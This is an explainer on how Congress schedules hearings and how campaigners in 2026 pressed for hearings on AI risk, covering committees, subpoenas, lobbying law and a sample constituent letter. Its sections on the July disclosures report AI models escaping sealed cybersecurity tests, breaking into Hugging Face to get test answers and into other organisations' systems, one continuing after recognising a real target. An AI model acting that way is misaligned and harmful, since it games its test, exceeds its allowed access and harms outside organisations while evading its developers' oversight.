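# Asking Congress for hearings on AI risk, and the case for the safeguards proposed

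## What is a congressional hearing, and who decides to hold one?

A congressional hearing is a formal meeting at which witnesses give evidence to a committee of the United States Congress and answer its members' questions on the record. Hearings are the main official way for legislators to gather information before they write or change laws. Several advocacy groups now urge Americans to ask their senators and representatives for hearings on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Few legislators can grant that request alone, because committee chairs decide which hearings take place. The chairs come from the majority party in each chamber. Republicans hold both chambers until 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both and gain the power to subpoena, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) noted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*.

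Most of the requests concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In 2026 these come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some developers have said they aim to build superintelligence, AI that would outperform the best humans at essentially every mental task. The campaigners' main fear is loss of control, when people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

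### Committees and their claims on AI

Rapallo (2026) notes in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* that the Constitution leaves each chamber to organise itself and does not mention committees or parties. Both chambers have chosen to work through committees. Heitshusen counts more than 200 committees and subcommittees in *Committee Types and Roles*. Standing committees are permanent and have defined subjects, while a select committee has a single subject and is often temporary. Both parties have seats on a committee, but the majority party almost always has more, and one of its members is the chair. The senior member from the other party is the ranking member.

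No standing committee has AI as its whole subject. Each chamber's rules assign committees broad subjects such as commerce, science, the courts and export controls, and AI falls under nearly all of them. In the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee can claim AI as a matter of interstate trade and consumer protection. The Science, Space, and Technology Committee oversees federal research and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. The Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with artificial intelligence in its title, and the Oversight and Government Reform Committee has one for cybersecurity and information technology. In the Senate, the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee has perhaps the broadest claim, but Judiciary, Banking (which handles export controls) and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs also have claims. Committees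 on the armed forces and intelligence get involved when a model bears on weapons or spying.

These overlaps lead to disputes because the committee that takes a subject gets to shape the law on it. A bill requiring developers to test frontier models could count as consumer protection, technical standards or national security. If the House sends a bill to several committees, each decides for itself whether to hold a hearing. A citizen can therefore ask several chairs for a hearing, but each can leave the matter to another. Some members have proposed a select committee on AI to get around this problem.

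A dispute over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, showed in late 2026 how committees can overlap. Members of both parties wanted answers about the company's compliance with export controls. Hendrix and Jackson listed an interview of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December with three House committees (Intelligence, Foreign Affairs and the select committee on China), while the Senate Banking Committee planned its own hearing for 3 December. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang briefing* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported on 30 November that Republicans had removed the Intelligence Committee from a briefing with Huang. Democratic sources said their party had no part in the decision.

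### Kinds of hearing

At a legislative hearing, committee members gather information for a bill, which may not have been written yet. At an oversight hearing, they examine how the executive branch carries out policy. They might ask the Commerce Department how it enforces limits on chip exports, for example. Investigative hearings usually concern alleged wrongdoing by officials, or private conduct that may call for a new law, and they tend to be more hostile. The Senate also holds confirmation hearings on the president's nominees. The boundaries between these types are loose, according to *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. An investigation can lead to a bill, and members can use a hearing on a bill to question an agency.

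A request for "a hearing on AI risk" does not specify what kind of hearing is wanted. A legislative hearing on loss of control might consist of researchers and executives summarising their views, while an investigative hearing on one company's safety record would more likely involve sworn witnesses and demands for internal documents.

A hearing does not change the text of a bill. Members do that at a markup, a separate committee meeting where they propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. A committee does not have to hold a markup after a hearing, and it must hold a hearing before a markup only in a few circumstances, such as for the annual budget.

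### From a proposed subject to a published record

Anyone can suggest a subject to a committee, but the chair generally controls the schedule and the agenda. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) lists influences on the decision, including a subject's national prominence, the president's initiatives, the interests of particular members and the subject's importance to interest groups and constituents (the people who live in a legislator's district or state). Letters and calls can therefore influence the decision, though the hearings they request compete with everything else the committee could do with its time.

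Once the chair agrees, the committee normally gives at least a week's public notice, and staff then look for witnesses. Nobody can testify without an invitation. Senate staff often interview candidates before the chair sends a formal letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees usually try to hear a range of views, but they are free to invite only one side. The choice of panel can determine much of what the public hears. For example, a committee could hold a hearing on AI with three AI executives and no outside researcher.

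Witnesses file written testimony in advance (at least a day before they appear, in the Senate). In the House, witnesses from outside government must also declare any related federal grants, federal contracts or money from foreign governments, and any role as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out these duties. They do not cover a private research grant from an AI company, which is a gap that matters for hearings on AI.

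At the hearing, witnesses summarise their statements and take questions. Each House committee member may question each witness for five minutes. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, although several of its committees have adopted one. Members commonly alternate between the parties, so a technical line of questioning can end just before it produces a useful answer. House committees can avoid this by giving chosen members or staff up to an hour, split equally between the parties.

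Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days, according to the Congressional Research Service's report on testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees in both chambers usually also publish a fuller record, which may include written answers to questions that members send after the hearing and letters from people who did not appear in person. A constituent who has no chance of being invited can ask a member to submit a letter for that record.

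### What an oath adds, and what a subpoena can compel

Most witnesses at legislative hearings are not under oath. In the House, the chair or a member the chair designates may swear in a witness, and in the Senate any senator may do so. A sworn witness who lies can be charged with perjury. An unsworn witness who lies can still be prosecuted, because the general federal law against material false statements covers congressional hearings, as the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* explains. Either crime ordinarily carries a maximum of five years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's shorter *False Statements and Perjury* (2018). An oath therefore gives prosecutors a second possible charge, and it makes the occasion more solemn.

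House committees can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. For an AI company, the documents could include internal test results or emails about a safety incident. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025) quotes the rule that lets committees issue subpoenas. A subpoena must serve a legitimate task of Congress and be relevant to the inquiry the chamber has authorised. Witnesses keep their constitutional rights, including the right not to incriminate themselves.

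A committee can issue a subpoena by debating and voting on it. If the committee approves it, a House chair must sign and serve it, even after voting against it. Many House committees, and some in the Senate, also let the chair issue one alone. Rapallo traces this practice in the House to the 1990s, when Dan Burton, the Republican chair of the Oversight Committee, issued more than 1,000 subpoenas without a vote.

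If the recipient of a subpoena refuses to comply, the full House or Senate can vote to send the case to federal prosecutors as contempt of Congress, or authorise a civil lawsuit. Both routes are slow and unusual, and generally need the majority party's support. Rapallo has counted 23 floor votes for contempt between 1980 and 2022. Congress obtains most information through voluntary cooperation. In one two-year House investigation of drug prices, committee staff obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without issuing a subpoena. The threat of a subpoena may have helped, though, and only the majority can make that threat credible.

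### What the minority can do without the chair

The minority's best-known right is to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. A majority of the committee's minority members must ask the chair before the hearing ends. The rule covers House committees and all Senate committees except Appropriations. It applies only to a hearing that the chair has already called, so it cannot be used to obtain a first hearing on AI risk. The chair also picks the date and can limit witnesses to the announced subject, and the minority cannot force anyone to attend. When House Republicans used the rule in 2019 to oppose statehood for the District of Columbia, the day for their witnesses came months after the original hearing.

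Members rarely invoke the minority witness rule formally. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls it a "backstop" that helps the minority in negotiation. In most hearings, the majority agrees to invite a witness or two of the minority's choosing. The ranking member is therefore a sensible person to ask if a campaign wants a particular researcher on a panel.

Three members of a committee can also request a special meeting on a specified matter. The chair then has three days to schedule it for a date within a week of the request. If the chair doesn't, a majority of the whole committee can call the meeting. On a 40-member committee split 22 to 18, all 18 minority-party members would need three votes from the majority party. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees* says the Senate's version is rarely used, but that chairs may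 schedule a meeting because they expect colleagues to try it.

At House hearings, members of the minority can put the majority on record by moving to subpoena a witness. Democrats on the Oversight Committee moved to subpoena Elon Musk in early 2025 and lost. They tried again four months later, at a hearing on AI in the federal government, and Republicans had to delay proceedings while they gathered enough members to defeat the motion. Senate rules give senators no equivalent right, and committee chairs there can usually rule such a motion out of order.

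The minority's remaining option is to hold an event without the majority. A "shadow hearing" can have a panel of witnesses, opening statements and cameras. It has no official standing and no power to compel anyone, but it can still attract attention. In 2012 Darrell Issa, the Republican chair of House Oversight, announced an all-male panel of religious leaders for a hearing on contraception and refused to add Sandra Fluke, a law student whom Democrats had proposed. Democrats held their own event for Fluke, which the public-affairs channel C-SPAN covered. The story grew, and Fluke went on to speak at the party's national convention.

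Roundtables are looser discussions. Committees sometimes hold them officially, but minority members also use the name for their own events, so it helps to check who is hosting. A briefing is usually private. Any member can ask a company or an expert for one, and the answers may be franker than in a public session, but the public normally gets no transcript.

None of these substitutes gives the minority control of the official agenda, but an election can. On 4 November 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, announced that she would seek to chair it (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). A ranking member who proposes an AI hearing in December 2026 could schedule it as chair in January 2027.

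### A constituent with a badly placed representative

Suppose that in February 2027 Republicans are in the minority and a voter asks for a hearing on loss of control of AI. The voter's representative is a Republican who sits only on the Agriculture and Veterans' Affairs committees. This representative cannot sign another committee's request for a special meeting, vote on its subpoenas, or join its minority members in demanding a day of hearings for their own witnesses.

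The representative can write to the Democratic chair of a relevant committee, and can ask the committee's Republican members to suggest a witness or raise the voter's question. The representative can also attend any hearing that takes place, because House rules forbid committees other than the Ethics Committee to exclude a member without a vote of the full House. Some committees let visiting members question witnesses, though not vote. The representative can also have staff seek answers from AI companies, or host a roundtable in the district.

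A letter to a chair or a company is likely to have more influence if a member of the majority party signs it, but that influence is still limited. In 2018 Elijah Cummings, then the ranking Democrat on House Oversight, persuaded the Republican Mark Meadows to co-sign a request for records on migrant children whom officials had separated from their families. The administration refused, and Meadows would not support a subpoena. Cummings became chairman in the next Congress, issued the subpoenas and got the records.

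## Who is asking citizens to demand hearings on AI risk, and what prompted them?

Most requests for a hearing on AI risk date from the second half of 2026. They began in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computer systems. More followed in September, after several Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. The requests came mainly from public-interest groups and Democratic members of Congress. Groups founded to campaign on the dangers of AI tend to ask for a particular bill or a ban instead.

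### The July disclosures

Concern about the most capable models had been growing since the spring. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

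OpenAI (2026) disclosed the first break-in on 21 July, in an account it later updated. According to that account, the company was measuring how well several models could hack, so it had left off safeguards that normally block hacking. The test environment was meant to keep the models off the internet, but they found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. They also used accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies' staff were in contact.

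Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three more cases on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case dated from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped.

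Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend). That may be right, but the company was assessing itself, and it planned to publish only one transcript in the near future. Neither company's case amounts to loss of control, because the models were pursuing tasks their developers had set, and OpenAI was able to deactivate its unreleased model afterwards. But two leading developers failed to contain models in tests they believed were sealed off, and Anthropic took months to find out.

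### The first demands for a hearing

On 28 July, between the two disclosures, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary.

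The first calls for a hearing came on 29 July, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's models had also broken into a customer's environment at a second company, Modal Labs. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote on social media that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, should answer questions under oath. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted Altman, who was in Washington that week, to explain himself to Congress in public before he left. Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* quotes both.

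Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation the same day, and two days later it sent Congress a letter co-signed by about 40 other organisations and ten individuals, mostly academics. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, asked Congress to investigate the OpenAI incident immediately and to examine whether frontier AI needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. It argued mainly that OpenAI alone had chosen the test, the goal and the safeguards, with no enforceable standard to meet, while outsiders bore the risk. The signatories ranged from Common Cause and Indivisible to local climate groups. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* described the coalition as public-interest and left-leaning, and doubted that a Republican Congress would act on its advice.

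In August, the digital rights group Fight for the Future took the demand to the public with a petition on its *Tell Lawmakers* page. Signers ask their representatives to demand a hearing at which OpenAI, Hugging Face and independent security researchers would testify under oath. The group argues that no independent party has publicly explained what happened or why the safeguards failed. Of all the requests made that summer, this one comes closest to a citizens' campaign for a hearing.

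Casar put his demand in writing on 10 August. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to work with the relevant committees to schedule open hearings immediately. They wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath, and independent experts to speak about the dangers. The 19 signatories, all Democrats, called the break-ins a possible "canary in the coal mine" for worse failures at institutions such as hospitals and banks. Their second reason for hearings was that AI could put millions of Americans out of work. A hearing that covers both subjects could easily spend more time on jobs than on loss of control.

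Johnson was unlikely to agree to a hearing. He had met Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" approach to regulation. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that only he and the Republican committee chairs could schedule the hearing. Casar's group therefore also sent OpenAI and Anthropic 23 questions to answer by 24 August, which it could do without the Speaker.

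Both companies replied. On 2 September, Rep. Greg Casar said that neither had been open enough and that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Delia Ramirez co-led the letter to Johnson and is the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee. She and her Republican counterpart, Andy Ogles, had also made a milder request, asking OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats.

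### The warnings from Anthropic staff

On 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Researchers had resigned from AI companies with warnings before, but this time, Fortune (2026) noted, current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

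Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on how to supervise advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes these statements, along with critics' reply that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

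It is hard to accuse Coxon of exaggerating. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation. His colleagues still worked for the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, but warning investors that a product may kill them would be an unusual way to attract them. A better objection is that outsiders cannot check the warnings. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and his post on X doesn't show how much of it rests on unpublished test results. A committee could ask him, and could ask Anthropic for the results.

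The posts quickly affected what members of Congress said, but not their schedule. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on 11 September that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee. But the House had only four more working days before the November election, and Republican leaders gave no sign of treating AI as urgent. One senior Democrat on a committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Many other Democrats talked about working on AI in 2027, if they won a majority in at least one chamber.

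Casar was no longer asking only for a hearing. In July, his best-known AI proposals concerned wages, prices and taxes, and he had not called for a pause. In early September, he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. After Coxon resigned, Casar wrote that Congress must hold hearings and pass the ban, according to Common Dreams.

### What the standing groups want

ControlAI has the narrowest aim of the groups that campaign on AI year-round. It wants a global ban on developing superintelligence because it believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, whoever builds it. ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and says citizens have sent their elected officials more than 195,000 messages asking for legislation to ban superintelligence. The group declines to support policies that it thinks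 don't address extinction, such as a moratorium on AI data centres. That separates it from many of the environmental groups that joined Public Citizen's letter.

PauseAI US also wants an international halt, which it describes as a global, indefinite pause on superhuman AI until people can be confident that the technology is safe. It is much smaller than ControlAI, with 194 meetings with lawmakers and just over 5,000 calls and emails by its own count. Volunteers at its *Grassroots action workshop* could ask for either an AI treaty or the more modest Risk Evaluation Act, a bill on government testing of advanced AI.

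5 Calls gives people phone numbers and short scripts on many political subjects, and other groups can supply the text. ControlAI wrote the text for *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which asks callers to urge their representative to cosponsor H.R. 9917. This bill, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, to report serious incidents and to submit systems for testing before release. The appeal cites both the Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter, but it does not ask for a hearing. ControlAI seeks a ban, and its part in the appeal suggests that it also sees some value in a weaker law.

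The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence from people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, according to its *Media room*. In February it launched a campaign for AI regulation that could spend up to $8 million, starting in five states, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). It also signed Public Citizen's letter, unlike the other four groups described here. Its online form, *Contact your Legislators*, generates a message on "unsafe AI development" that users can edit to ask for a hearing.

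The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, is the least committed to a single request. Its *Reach Your Officials About AI* lets people choose the issues they care about and gives them a matching draft. The center's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, has priorities that would suit a national security office: American chip manufacturing, the security of computing hardware, the prevention of malicious use, and international cooperation on safety. It lists neither a hearing nor a ban among them.

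The ban bill has drawn in groups with no history of work on AI risk. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes to outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, backs the ban with a form letter on its page *Congress: It's Time to Ban Artificial Superintelligence!*. Campaigners were quick to use statements by Anthropic insiders, but the letter changes what Hubinger said. He had given a personal estimate for the next decade, while the letter states flatly that AI has a greater than 10% chance of destroying humanity, with no time limit. If a constituent sends that sentence to a sceptical office, the staff can easily dismiss it.

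### Why ask for a hearing first?

The argument for a hearing begins with who holds the evidence. Fight for the Future's petition slightly overstates the problem when it tells signers that the only information so far comes from conference talks and the companies' own accounts. Hugging Face was the victim and had its own reasons to be accurate, and OpenAI arranged for two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. But in a follow-up letter to OpenAI, Rep. Greg Casar complained that hand-picked investigators had received six days of supervised access. They did not see all of the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. By Fight for the Future's chronology, the models' activity began in May, so the review would have missed its first weeks.

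Casar asked for OpenAI's logs by letter and did not get them, but a committee could subpoena them. Testimony alone would achieve less, since a chief executive can truthfully say under oath that they have not read the logs. A request for hearings is therefore most useful if it covers documents as well as witnesses. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch (2026) asked for both in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, including all relevant incident reports and technical findings. He singled out the period after Hugging Face had repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI discovered it. This is a good subject for a hearing because particular people at OpenAI should know what happened then.

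Supporters also argue that members can agree to ask questions before they agree on a remedy. In August, Casar's group left the remedy open and asked what types of regulation would prevent another incident. The record from 2026 only partly supports this argument. Ogles and Ramirez agreed across party lines to seek a briefing, but no Republican signed the letter asking for hearings. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, had a Republican sponsor from the start, as did the FRONTIER Act, an AI oversight bill from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. A moderate bill may be politically easier for a Republican to support, because a public hearing with chief executives under oath embarrasses the companies, and a request that accuses Congress of having "completely failed" embarrasses the party in charge.

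The objection to hearings is that they can replace action. Members can question an executive on camera, appear to have dealt with the problem and then vote on nothing. They can also use information-gathering to avoid the subject. The anonymous Democrat who doubted Coxon liked the idea of a select committee because its members could learn about AI and "do that work for me". ControlAI and PauseAI US already think that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, and a fuller account of the Hugging Face incident is unlikely to change that view. If they are right about how little time is left, months of fact-finding would use up time needed for action.

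Many campaigners ask for both hearings and legislation. Trahan wanted Congress to hold hearings and move the FRONTIER Act. *Push for congressional regulation of AI*, a September petition on Resistbot, a service that sends messages to officials, warned against "half-measures" and made six requests, including the ban bill, the Kill Switch Act, a dedicated committee and hearings. It had gathered 135 signatures towards a goal of 250. However, an office that receives six requests can answer only the easiest, and a hearing is easier to grant than a ban. A constituent worried about this could ask for a legislative hearing on a named bill, such as H.R. 9917, and a date for its markup. Committee members could still question the companies about what happened in July, and they would have a text to amend afterwards.

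## What are citizens told to say and do, and what rules apply?

Campaign groups offer citizens many ways to contact Congress, from signing a petition in seconds to spending most of a long weekend at a lobby day. Most of the wording they supply is a request for a law or a general warning about AI, so people who want a hearing usually have to write that request themselves. They are free to do this because lobbying rules apply mainly to paid lobbyists and to the charities that organise the messages.

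### Petitions, emails and calls

Signing a petition takes the least effort. People who sign the Fight for the Future petition for a hearing make a fairly precise request without writing anything, but the drawback is that they all make the same request.

Form emails take a minute or two to send. The Future of Life Institute asks users for their details, and its software finds their representative and senators, drafts a message and sends it. Any reply from an office goes to the user by email. The Center for AI Safety tool can also reach state legislators if the user gives a home address.

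ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers a choice of email, letter or phone call and estimates that each takes one to three minutes. ControlAI's *Mail your Congress Members* explains that the group prints and posts the letters. The group also runs MicroCommit, which gives supporters small tasks that take about five minutes a week.

ControlAI's *Write to your representative* gives people outside the United States and Britain a full email to copy. The email cites warnings of extinction from AI company leaders and scientists, notes that several companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway, and asks the official to call publicly for new laws and help form a coalition for a ban. The argument is easy to follow, but the sender adds only a name and a constituency. The text also has a small error ("it's most preeminent experts"), which would reveal that an unedited email was copied.

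Someone who wants a hearing can keep the opening of a ready-made draft and replace its request with the name of a committee and a subject. People who would rather write their own message can use PauseAI's *Email Builder*, a web app.

Phone scripts are even shorter. In the 5 Calls script for the AI Kill Switch Act, callers give their name, city and ZIP code, ask the member to cosponsor H.R. 9917, offer one reason and say thank you. 5 Calls tells callers who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that the office counts the call.

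Callers should check the material before using it. The script has a space for a senator's name, but senators cannot cosponsor a House bill. The background note says that Anthropic's most powerful model broke into nearly all of "the agency's classified systems" during an authorised test, but it doesn't name the agency. A caller who repeated that claim could not answer if a staff member asked which agency it was.

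### A meeting with staff

Felix De Simone wrote PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* for people who have never lobbied anyone. He says every voter can seek meetings with at least three offices, those of their representative and two senators. The first step is to look for a meeting request form on the member's website, or to email or call if there isn't one. He advises phoning if two weeks pass without an answer. He also suggests allowing four to six weeks between the request and the meeting, so someone who asks in early December 2026 could expect to meet staff in January, as the new committee chairs take over.

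The guide ranks an online meeting with the Washington office above an in-person meeting in the district. Washington staff handle policy, while district staff mostly help constituents with services. Visitors will probably meet one or more staff members rather than the legislator.

The guide advises constituents to prepare for the meeting by looking up what the member has said about AI, which related bills the member has supported and which committees the member sits on. Its list of relevant committees is too short for anyone seeking a hearing. The list includes House Science and Senate Commerce but omits House Energy and Commerce and both chambers' Judiciary committees.

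The guide's sample agenda is for a 30-minute meeting. After five minutes of introductions, the constituent has ten minutes to present the problem as a story that covers some context, the danger, how it affects them personally, a solution and what lawmakers can do. In the guide's example, a parent is frightened for a child's future and wants outside experts to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The constituent then takes five minutes to make a specific request, such as "Can we count on Representative XYZ to co-sponsor/support the bill?" The staff member will probably promise to get back to them. In the last ten minutes, the constituent asks questions, for instance about the member's priorities and other AI activity in Congress.

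De Simone recommends making a specific request even when there is no bill to support. His example, asking the member to "make AI safety a priority" and talk to colleagues, is weak because neither side could easily tell later whether that had happened. A request for a hearing works better because the constituent can ask the member to write to a named committee chair, then check whether the letter was sent.

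The guide advises constituents to email the staff on the day of the meeting to thank them and repeat the request. It recommends a second email two weeks later, and constituents can ask for another meeting after four weeks or more. It also recommends leaving a two-page summary and bringing people from different backgrounds, who can each tell their own story.

### The April 2026 lobby day

A lobby day puts many such meetings into a day or two. PauseAI US held its first national one, PauseCon, in Washington from 11 to 14 April 2026. Volunteers spent Sunday training and met with congressional offices on Monday and Tuesday. They also demonstrated outside the Capitol on Monday afternoon, with a police permit.

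*Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an account of the event by a participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. De Simone arranged meetings for at least 60 people, which spared them one of the hardest steps. Volunteers were to ask first for a global treaty to halt frontier AI development and for a public statement on the risk of extinction. The Risk Evaluation Act was the moderate alternative.

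They were also to ask members of the foreign affairs committees and the House China committee for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for a hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation. PauseAI US was therefore already seeking hearings in private meetings three months before the public calls of July. But the participant's group met only Democratic offices, which had little influence over committees that Republicans controlled.

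The participant found that meetings went best in pairs, with one person explaining the technology and the other the policy. It was harder to judge what the meetings achieved, because staff are polite to everyone. At one office nobody was available, and at another Representative Veronica Escobar was held up by a vote and could only say hello. The participant was enthusiastic and already shared the group's fears, so the account is useful mainly as evidence of how a lobby day works and cannot establish that any member changed position.

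### How much does the wording matter?

A view almost opposite to De Simone's circulated in late July 2026. According to this view, the exact wording of an email hardly matters, because a staff member will glance at it and add one to a count of people who want AI regulated. Demands to halt AI now and to prepare for a later slowdown would be counted the same way. On this view, people should copy a draft and send it while the news is fresh.

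The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the argument about counting applied to emails sent when no particular bill was at issue, while De Simone was preparing people for a half-hour conversation. But counting is still a problem for anyone who wants a hearing, since that request is lost if the office records the message only as support for AI regulation. It makes sense to name the hearing and the committee in the subject line, ask for something that needs a yes or no, and phone if no answer comes.

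### A sample request

This letter supposes that the writer is a hospital nurse. Anyone else should replace the second sentence with something true about their own life.

> **Subject: Please ask the House Science Committee for a hearing on AI containment**
>
> Dear Representative [name],
>
> I live in [town, ZIP code]. I am a nurse, and my patients depend on computer systems that I can't protect myself.
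>
> In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. Anthropic took months to notice.
>
> Will you write to the chair of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee and ask for a public hearing by the end of March 2027? The subject should be whether AI companies can detect and stop a model that gets out of a test. I would like the committee to obtain the companies' monitoring records, and then to question under oath the people who run these tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, someone from Hugging Face, and a researcher with no financial ties to an AI company.
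>
> I want them to answer this: if a model got out tonight, how long would you take to notice, and who could shut it down?
>
> Please tell me whether you will write to the chair.
>
> [Name and street address]

The letter goes to the writer's own representative, who has a reason to care about a constituent, and asks for something any member can do. It names one committee so that chairs can't leave the subject to each other. The House Science Committee is a reasonable choice because of its role in technical standards. The letter refers to the chair by title rather than by name because the chair will change in January.

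The subject is narrow so that the hearing doesn't drift into jobs or chatbots. Casar and colleagues named no committees in their August letter to the Speaker. That suited a public demand from members of Congress, but a single constituent needs to be more specific so that the office has less to work out.

The proposed witnesses include people who ran the tests, because they are more likely than a chief executive to know what happened. Hugging Face can describe the attack from the victim's side, and the independent researcher can challenge the companies' answers. A full answer to the question would give a length of time and the name of a person or team, so an evasive answer would be easy to spot.

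### Who has to register as a lobbyist?

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, which includes asking Congress for a hearing. But the Supreme Court said in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not require policymakers to listen or respond.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires professional lobbying operations to register and file public reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. An unpaid citizen who writes to Congress every day is not a lobbyist under this definition, and neither is a volunteer at a lobby day.

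A group's paid organiser might count as a lobbyist. An organiser who spends 25% of their working time on meetings with congressional staff about a bill is over the 20% threshold, and meets the definition after the second contact. Their employer must then register within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying that quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in quarterly income from the client. Asking for a meeting doesn't count as a lobbying contact, but the time spent arranging it can count towards the 20%.

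The act does not cover grassroots lobbying, in which a group urges the public to press legislators. A group could pay for a campaign that produced 100,000 emails to Congress, and none of that money would count towards the $16,000. Tax law covers grassroots lobbying, but its limits apply to charities.

### When does a charity's appeal count as lobbying?

According to the IRS, the federal tax authority, charities with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do some lobbying but risk losing that status if they do too much. Educating the public about a policy issue does not count as lobbying.

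Charities can choose between two ways of measuring their lobbying. Many of the detailed rules apply to those that elect the "expenditure test", which looks at money. For these charities, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Charity Excise Taxes* (2020) treats a message to the public as grassroots lobbying only if it does three things:

- refers to specific legislation
- reflects a view on that legislation
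- encourages the recipient to take action on it, for instance by telling them to contact a legislator or giving them a petition to send

"Pass H.R. 9917" meets the first two conditions, and a request to call a representative about it meets the third. The 5 Calls script would count if such a charity paid to distribute it. An appeal for a specific proposal counts even if nobody has introduced it as a bill.

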